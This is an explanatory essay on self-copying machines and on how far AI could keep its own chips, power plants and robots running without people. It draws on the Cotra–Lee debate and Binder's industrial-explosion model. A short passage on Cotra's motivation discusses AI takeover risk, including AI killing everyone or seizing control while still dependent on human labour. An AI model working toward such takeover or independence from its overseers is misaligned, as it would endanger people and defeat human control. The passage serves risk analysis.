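Designers use the term "vitamin parts" for the parts that a mostly self-copying system has to import. These are usually light but hard to make, such as computer chips, precision instruments and ball bearings. NASA's team cited earlier studies that found space factories could achieve 90–96% closure, though those factories did not copy themselves.

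A 100-ton seed that grows a thousandfold becomes a 100,000-ton factory. At 96% closure, about 4,000 tons of the added weight is vitamin parts that have to be imported. That is much less than sending the whole factory, but it is 40 times the weight of the original seed and equivalent to about 160 Apollo missions. At 90% closure, the imports come to about 10,000 tons.

A limit on imports can also end exponential growth. If people on Earth can send only 100 tons of vitamin parts a year, a factory with 96% closure can add at most 2,500 tons a year, however many machines it has. Once it reaches that limit, it grows by the same amount each year.

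*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) explains why designers accept this drawback at first. Making chips takes heavy equipment, which would be expensive to launch and would use up much of the new industry's resources. The paper proposes landing simpler machines that cannot copy themselves and having each generation build a more advanced one, until the industry can make everything it needs.

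Later designs involve similar compromises. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) finds that a space probe could in theory copy all its systems, but for practical reasons it would carry circuitry and electric parts from Earth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar factory made of 20-tonne modules, each with about 2 megawatts of nuclear power. The factory needs material from asteroids as well as the Moon to reach full matter closure.

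### Printers that print some of their own parts

People have built simple self-copying devices since the 1950s. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions chains of wooden blocks by Lionel Penrose and model trains by Homer Jacobson. Both used ready-made parts and could do little except copy themselves.

The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath to build something more useful, a 3D printer that can print many of its own parts. It prints by laying down melted plastic in thin layers. Bowyer's team gave the designs away. The owner of one printer could print parts for another, buy the rest and assemble it.

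*Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a thesis on the first version of RepRap, reports that the printer made 48% of its own parts, not counting fasteners. A printer assembled from those parts then made one of its own. The thesis estimates that a redesign could raise the share to 67%, and that new tools for printing resin, a conductive alloy and flexible plastic could raise it to 94%. RepRap's website later put the share at 70%, and said that future versions would make their own circuitry but not their chips.

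These percentages count parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. A printer that made 94% of its own parts would still need chips from elsewhere and could not print without them. It also could not assemble the parts itself.

RepRap printers spread quickly. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 after two and a half years. If there was one at the start, the number doubled about every two and a half months, much faster than NASA's factory would have. But ordinary industry supplied the motors, chips and plastic, and people assembled the printers. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), very few owners printed other printers, because a mass-produced printer cost much less than printing the parts for a single copy and buying the rest.

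### Robots that grow from ready-made modules

Researchers at Columbia University have worked on assembly, the step that RepRap leaves to people. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built robotic bars called Truss Links. Each is 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43, and attaches to other bars with a magnet at each end. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

In the main experiment, six bars joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into a flat kite shape with a tail. The kite crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster on a downhill slope. In other tests, a robot dropped a bar that had lost power and replaced it, and a tetrahedron helped loose bars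 form another tetrahedron. This last test worked in three of ten attempts with the final arrangement of the equipment.

A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a preset movement. The researchers had also made the bars, from bought components that cost more than $200 per bar. Both are allowed under their definition of robot metabolism, which rules out physical help from anything except similar robots but lets a robot receive finished modules and doesn't specify who controls it.

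Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat six-bar shape appeared in 44% of them and the tetrahedron in none. The researchers still conclude that the bars could grow by acting randomly given enough time, which may be true, but their experiments did not show it.

A newer project from the same laboratory extends this work from growth to reproduction. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built modules that each contain two motors, a battery and a small computer. Five modules make a robot called a seal, and three make one called a trilobite. A person steered a complete seal to five loose modules, one after another, and each attached by magnets. The five modules folded into a second seal, and a preset sequence of movements pulled the two seals apart. The second seal could then move under remote control.

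The trilobite reproduced in the same way. Each type of robot has reproduced once, and nobody has tested whether an offspring can reproduce, so neither has passed NASA's fertility test. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a step in which the parent copies its program into the offspring, and the loose modules already contained computers that could follow the operator's commands. By Doubrovinski's test, this is closer to assembly than to self-reproduction, because a change to the parent's program would not pass to its offspring.

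The table shows how far each machine has closure. The first two exist only on paper.

| Machine | Matter | Energy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts | Needs finished parts | Comes from its surroundings | Complete |
| NASA's lunar factory | Complete, if it can make its own chips | Solar cells that it makes itself | Computer on site, but nobody has written the software |
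| RepRap | Prints about half to 70% of its parts; people supply the rest | Mains electricity | Prints from a file, but people assemble the copy |
| Truss Links | Make no parts | Batteries that people supply | A person steers |
| Seal and trilobite robots | Make no parts | Batteries that people supply | A person steers; separation is automatic |

Neither RepRap, which makes parts, nor the Columbia robots, which assemble parts, can do both. A machine that could do both would still be unable to make motors, batteries or chips.

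### Why nobody has built the lunar factory

After the 1980 study, NASA's new leaders chose not to fund the plan, according to Freitas and Merkle. The ten years Frosch forecast passed long ago, but the work he had in mind never began, so nobody knows whether that would have been enough time. His forecast therefore differs from those for driverless cars, which missed their dates even though companies spent billions on them.

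Companies have also had little reason to build such a factory on Earth. A company that wants more printers can buy motors from one specialist and chips from another, and each will make them more cheaply than a machine that has to make everything. Self-copying makes economic sense mainly where transport is extremely expensive, as on the Moon, or where there are no people to do the work. This makes the absence of self-copying factories weaker evidence that they are impossible.

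Lack of demand is only part of the explanation. The Columbia researchers want robots that maintain and copy themselves. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, Hod Lipson, who heads the laboratory, says of future robots that "we can't rely on humans to maintain these machines". But in October 2026 his team still had to steer its robots to each spare module. Better AI may soon take over the steering, since other robots already find and handle objects in unfamiliar rooms, but it would not by itself provide the mines, furnaces and chip plants needed to make the modules. At present only the world's industry as a whole can make all its own machines, and it relies on people at nearly every stage.

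## Could AI keep its own chips, power and robots running without people?

Anyone with a language model's files can load them onto a second set of computers, and the copy will work as well as the original, but making those computers is much harder. People still mine the materials, run the chip factories and repair the power lines, so even an AI that could do every office job would eventually stop working if people disappeared.

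### From the quartz mine to the power plant

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin slices of very pure silicon. To make wafers, a company melts refined silicon at more than 1,400°C in a quartz pot called a crucible, dips in a small crystal, and slowly pulls it out while turning it. The silicon hardens around the crystal into a large cylinder, which is then sliced. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* explains that the crucible must also be very pure, or its impurities would leach into the silicon. Each crucible can be used only once. About 70–90% of the quartz for these crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

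Most of this quartz never becomes part of a chip, but a self-sufficient AI would still need it, because the AI would have to replace whatever its machines use up.

People still do much of the work at Spruce Pine. Pictures in The Quartz Corp's *High purity quartz* show staff using a microscope and packing the finished product. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* described one plant as a ghost town because its workers were out helping their community. (Hunterbrook is tied to an investment fund and may have had a financial interest in the story.) The mines restarted within weeks, but without people, robots would have had to repair the damage.

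The wafers then go to a chip factory, or fab. At the Arizona fab of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, overhead tracks carry about 700 sealed pods of wafers between machines. Even so, Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) reports a workforce of about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff.

TSMC's job advertisements show that its technicians maintain the production machines, manage gases, chemicals and ultrapure water, keep the air clean, and look after electrical equipment of up to 230,000 volts. Some also join an emergency team that deals with fires and chemical spills, according to TSMC's *Facilities Instrumentation and Controls Technician*. In 2025 the company planned six fabs in Phoenix and needed thousands more workers, as Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reported.

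Finished chips go into data centres, where they sometimes fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults, most of them in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software restarted the training with little human help in all but three cases, but it cannot physically replace a failed chip.

The data centre also needs electricity. A nuclear plant shuts down every 18 to 24 months for refuelling and brings in hundreds of extra workers to do it. Solar panels need less attention, but somebody still has to replace them and repair power lines after storms.

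### Two definitions that remove the people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone she hoped would be harder to dispute than AGI. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

AIs would have to make constant repairs to stay switched on, and making more copies of themselves would be harder. At first they could shrink their programs to fit more copies onto the same chips, but eventually they would have to open mines and build chip factories. As Cotra notes, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, which would require new scientific discoveries.

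Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a related definition of AGI in December 2024. As Coinlive reported it, an AI is AGI if, once loaded into robot bodies, it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans vanished.

Buterin's definition is about ability, because it assumes the AI is given robot bodies. Cotra's also depends on what people have already built. Suppose an AI could run every power plant through robots, but people still ran them all when a plague struck. The AI would meet Buterin's definition, but it would meet Cotra's only if it could get enough robots working before the power failed. Cotra likes this feature of her definition because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, with regulation and habit delaying them by at most a couple of years.

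She is interested in the milestone because of the risk of AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. She warns that this does not guarantee safety, since AI might seize control while still relying on people for physical work.

Yamakawa (2024) gave an earlier, far more pessimistic estimate in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. The paper listed 21 technologies that AI would need in order to survive without people, from self-repair to mining, and concluded that mastering them all could take more than a century. But Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking the language models of the time, so they are weak evidence of how hard the engineering would be.

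### Forecasts of ten years and fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and driverless cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

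Lee accepts that AI might be clever enough within ten years but doubts that it would have suitable bodies. Besides the weakness of robot hands, he stresses durability. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

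How much this matters depends on the cost of each repair. A robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour does about $5,000 worth of work in a week if it runs around the clock. It is still a bargain if its weekly repairs cost $500, but at $6,000 they cost more than its work is worth.

Without people, the comparison would be in hours of work. Suppose each robot runs for 168 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 17 hours of other robots' work, including making the new motor. Repairs then take about a tenth of the robots' time. If each repair takes 170 hours, the robots cannot keep up even if they do nothing but repairs. Neither Cotra nor Lee offered figures for this, and the answer would change as designs improved.

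Lee also argues from experience. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks this is because they needed more engineering and human maintenance than a business with thin margins could easily afford, not because a breakthrough was missing. He gives a similar explanation for Waymo's slow expansion.

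The sidewalk robots are good evidence that a working machine can take years to spread. They are weaker evidence about chip plants, because the rewards there are much larger, as the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out. Lee wondered whether replacing a chip plant's workers would raise its profits much, since the savings on wages might be modest and the machines might run no faster. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

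Even after someone builds a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. That alone would take all of Cotra's ten years. But if she is right that robots mainly lack good control, companies could start building the robots before the software is ready and update them later.

The two forecasts also differ over technologies that do not yet exist. Lee compares robots with aircraft, which outdo birds in some ways, although nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. A hand that heals after a cut may also need something other than steel and plastic. Cotra agrees that new technology may be necessary but thinks it could arrive sooner than Lee expects. Superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that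 copy themselves.

That possibility is hard to assess. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies are to build. Until someone does, this path is a reason to be less certain about the date, but only a weak reason to expect an early one.

### What chip workers know

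Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the workers knew is not written down. For example, one engineer may know which settings prevent a certain fault in a particular machine.

TSMC's move to Arizona is the nearest thing to a real test of this. Most of the company's know-how is in Taiwan, where 87% of its more than 83,000 employees work, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success*. fDi Intelligence reported that TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, mainly because too few workers had the expertise to get it running. Rest of World found that the company had moved hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families to Arizona.

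The delay supports Lee's argument, because TSMC had its own documents and machines and still needed experienced people on site. The fab now works, so experts can pass the knowledge on in person within a few years, but Lee's imagined survivors would have no experts to teach them.

Some of TSMC's trouble in Arizona would not affect robots, because they could work night shifts. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, once remarked that when a machine breaks at one in the morning, Taiwanese staff fix it at two and Americans fix it the next morning. Industry Today's *TSMC's Arizona Lesson for Manufacturers* attributes this difference to working habits rather than technical knowledge.

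Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the work of fab engineers while those engineers are still there, because automating that work is profitable. Cotra also argues that future AI may be intelligent enough to manage an unfamiliar task as a capable newcomer would, by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first, and learning from its mistakes.

The first reply works best for faults that happen often enough to provide training examples. The second covers rare faults, but it relies on continual learning, which Dwarkesh Patel says current models lack. It also assumes that the AI can tolerate mistakes. A wafer may spend months in a fab before anyone can test the finished chips, so learning by trial and error could be slow. An AI that depended on the fab for spare chips could not let production stop for too long.

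### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. A specialised robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and a person can bring it parts. This approach makes commercial sense, but it could leave AI dependent on people for a very long time.

The remaining tasks are also spread across the world. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be at that mine when a robot gets stuck.

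Suppose a site has enough work for five people and robots do 99% of it. The remaining 1% comes to 24 minutes a day. One person could cover 20 such sites if they were next door to each other. If they are hundreds of miles apart, each may need its own person, who would spend most of the day waiting. The number of people needed therefore depends on how many places need them as well as how much work is left.

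Cotra suggested that an AI population might one day get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thought tens of millions was more likely. But he agreed that a weaker milestone could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. At that stage, AI would make all the important decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions.

Collier also asked about the thousands of minor components needed for a chip, since nobody has much incentive to train an AI to make each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make them. She points out that developers trained models on a very broad range of text, and the models improved at essay writing, coding and answering history questions together, without developers having to automate each task separately. The same could happen with physical work, though companies first need similarly broad training data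 for robots.

### Binder's calculation of how fast machines could multiply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, found that a fully automated economy using American methods from 2017 could double its output about once a year. The calculation uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and other tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

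An invented economy shows how the method works. It makes only machines and buildings, and it needs stocks of both to make more of either.

| Stock needed | To make $1 of machines a year | To make $1 of buildings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| Buildings | $0.80 | $0.40 |

Suppose it makes $5 million of machines and $4 million of buildings a year. The stocks it needs are

machines: 0.6 × 5 + 1.0 × 4 = $7.0 million

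buildings: 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = $5.6 million

Each stock is 1.4 times the yearly output of the same good. Mathematicians call 1.4 the largest eigenvalue of the table, and this mix of goods its eigenvector. If the economy adds everything it makes to its stocks, both grow at a rate of 1/1.4, or about 0.71 a year. With continuous growth, the time to double is

ln 2 × 1.4 ≈ 0.97 years

This economy's growth rate depends on its mix of machines and buildings. If it made them in equal amounts, it would run short of machines, and the two could grow together at only 0.625 a year.

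This example ignores wear and materials. If a tenth of all stocks wore out each year, growth would fall to about 0.61 and doubling would take 1.13 years. The full calculation also subtracts the steel, electricity and other goods that industries use up. For every industry,

output − materials used up − replacements for wear = growth rate × stock needed

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses 398 of the industries and adds robots at $30,000 each, plus computers to run them. The table gives results for plants that run around the clock, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

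| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling takes 1.5 years before adding the later assumptions. Most of the cost is in the machinery, metal and buildings that an economy needs to produce more of the same.

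Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Redirecting all this production would take time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy output would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Power plants need a lot of equipment, and the US now makes too little machinery and metal for rapid growth.

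In a later part, Binder redesigns production for robots by removing offices, for example, and using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Doubling then takes four to eight months. At that speed, construction delays matter much more. In a simple version of the model,

growth rate = rate without delays × e^(−growth rate × delay)

With a half-year delay, a growth rate of 0.79 falls to about 0.59, and a rate of 2 falls to about 1.13. Making production 2.5 times as efficient therefore speeds up growth by a factor of only 1.9.

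### Full automation as an assumption

Binder's calculation assumes, but does not show, that machines can do everything the workers did. It replaces the wages in each industry with the cost of robots and computers. The tables record what a mine pays its staff, but not how they do tasks such as freeing a jammed conveyor belt.

Binder argues separately for the assumption of full automation. He says an AI that could do every remote job would already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, and that people have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, including surgery. This makes full automation plausible, but robots working alone are still much less reliable than machines controlled by people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder recognises that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be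 right. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

Averages over whole industries can also hide a bottleneck. In comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that production of the most advanced chips might be too complex to double every year, however much companies spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs and that building more fabs could make up for long delays. But he had not looked into the question in detail, and he accepted that one of his larger sectors might hide such a bottleneck.

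The reader has a point, because a small share of spending does not make something easy to replace. Crucibles are a tiny part of the economy, but wafer production needs them. They resemble the vitamin parts of NASA's lunar factory, which were light but essential. A shortage would matter less if engineers had time to find a substitute, and the growth Binder describes would take years to get going, which could give them that time.

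### If one task in twenty still needs people

Binder answers the objection about the last few tasks by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could all move to that one. Production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour.

Suppose 100 million people share twenty equal tasks, with five million on each. After robots take over nineteen of them, all 100 million can do the twentieth, which is twenty times as many as before. So the arithmetic is right, provided that everyone can do the remaining task wherever it arises. More generally,

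possible growth in output = share of workers who can do the task ÷ share of all work it takes up

| Share of work left to people | Share of workers who can do it | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | Up to 20 times |
| 5% | 25% | Up to 5 times |
| 10% | 25% | Up to 2.5 times |
| 5% | 0%, because no people are left | None |

TSMC's experience suggests that the share of people who can do this work might be small at first. A former accountant can't learn to maintain a chipmaking machine in a week, and may not want to move to a mine in Chile. AI could give workers instructions through an earpiece, but this would help more with simple physical tasks than with those that require manual skill. These limits weaken Binder's claim but don't refute it, because even a fivefold increase would transform the economy.

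At one doubling a year, output would reach twenty times today's level in a little over four years. After that, growth would depend on the supply of people unless the last task had been automated, which Binder expects to have happened by then. In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) put more weight on such weak links, which they think will slow any explosion in growth. When production requires every task, rapid progress on most of them helps only until the slowest one limits output.

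The last row of the table matters most for self-sufficiency. Binder's twentyfold growth requires people to do the remaining task. If they all died, anything that depended on that task would stop. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while AI still couldn't survive without people.

### Counting robots

A growing machine economy would need a great many robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how many robots the world makes.

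| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

The average doubling time across all types is about three years. The doubling time for humanoids is much shorter, but Denain and Rivière do not trust it as a trend. The numbers are still tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work.

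If humanoids became very useful, the first shortage would probably be of precision gears. A motor spins fast but turns weakly, so a robot needs a set of gears called a reducer at each main joint to slow the motion and make it stronger. In Epoch's standard design, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

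That would leave none for other uses. Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit. More dexterous hands would need many more small gears, although grippers can already do a lot of warehouse work.

At 500,000 a year, making the 100 million robots Lee mentioned would take 200 years. But precision gears are much easier to make than chips, since they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are thousands of times looser. Denain and Rivière think that a surge in demand at the end of 2027 could raise production to between 5 and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, if suppliers expanded aggressively. At 10 million a year, making 100 million would take ten years.

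Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, twice as long as Epoch's average. The figures differ partly because Forethought counts all existing robots, whereas Epoch counts the robots made each year.

Suppose there are 1,000 robots and factories make 100 a year, with yearly production doubling every three years. After three years, factories make 200 a year, but there are only about 1,430 robots. The total takes more than five years to reach 2,000, even if no robot wears out. It eventually doubles every three years too, but only once the original 1,000 are a small part of it. The two estimates may also cover different machines and years. Epoch's average includes vacuum cleaners and drones, and its trend runs from 2022 to 2025.

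For the future, Forethought estimates that robots could double in number in about a year once AI controls them as well as people control their bodies. It reaches this estimate in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce about $2.6 of value a year from $5.4 of equipment and buildings. At that rate, physical capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and Forethought expects round-the-clock work and better management to shorten this.
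- A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building factories quickly raises this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it again.

These results are close to Binder's but only partly independent of them. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the first method, and both assume AI has already solved the problem of control. Forethought is also less certain than its headline figure suggests, since its appendix ends with "a few years" as the likely initial doubling time.

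Epoch's forecasts are slower because Denain and Rivière assume that people build the factories, and they leave out the effect of robots building more robots. They expect that feedback to matter only once many capable robots are already at work.

### What would change each forecast

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch over the next few years. Cotra would expect AI to become self-sufficient later if general-purpose robots stopped improving. They have kept improving so far, although the robots in Figure's home trials were still far too unreliable for a chip plant.

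Lee would expect AI to keep its hardware running without people sooner if humanoid robots quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. He says they would not need good hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Epoch's figures show that humanoid production is rising, but they will be better evidence when customers buy the robots mainly to do work.

Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of chipmaking or power production as progress. Lee thinks more specialised robots, without many humanoids, would be a sign that people were keeping an essential role. TSMC's overhead tracks fit his description, since they move the wafers while thousands of people do other jobs in the same plant.

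Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and count how many people AI still depends on. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute it. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that removing all the people from any major sector would still stop its output entirely. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines could first just barely keep a sector going without people, and expects AI research to reach it well before chipmaking and power do. A mine or power plant that ran for a year with no human staff, on site or remote, would be early evidence that physical production was approaching adequacy too.
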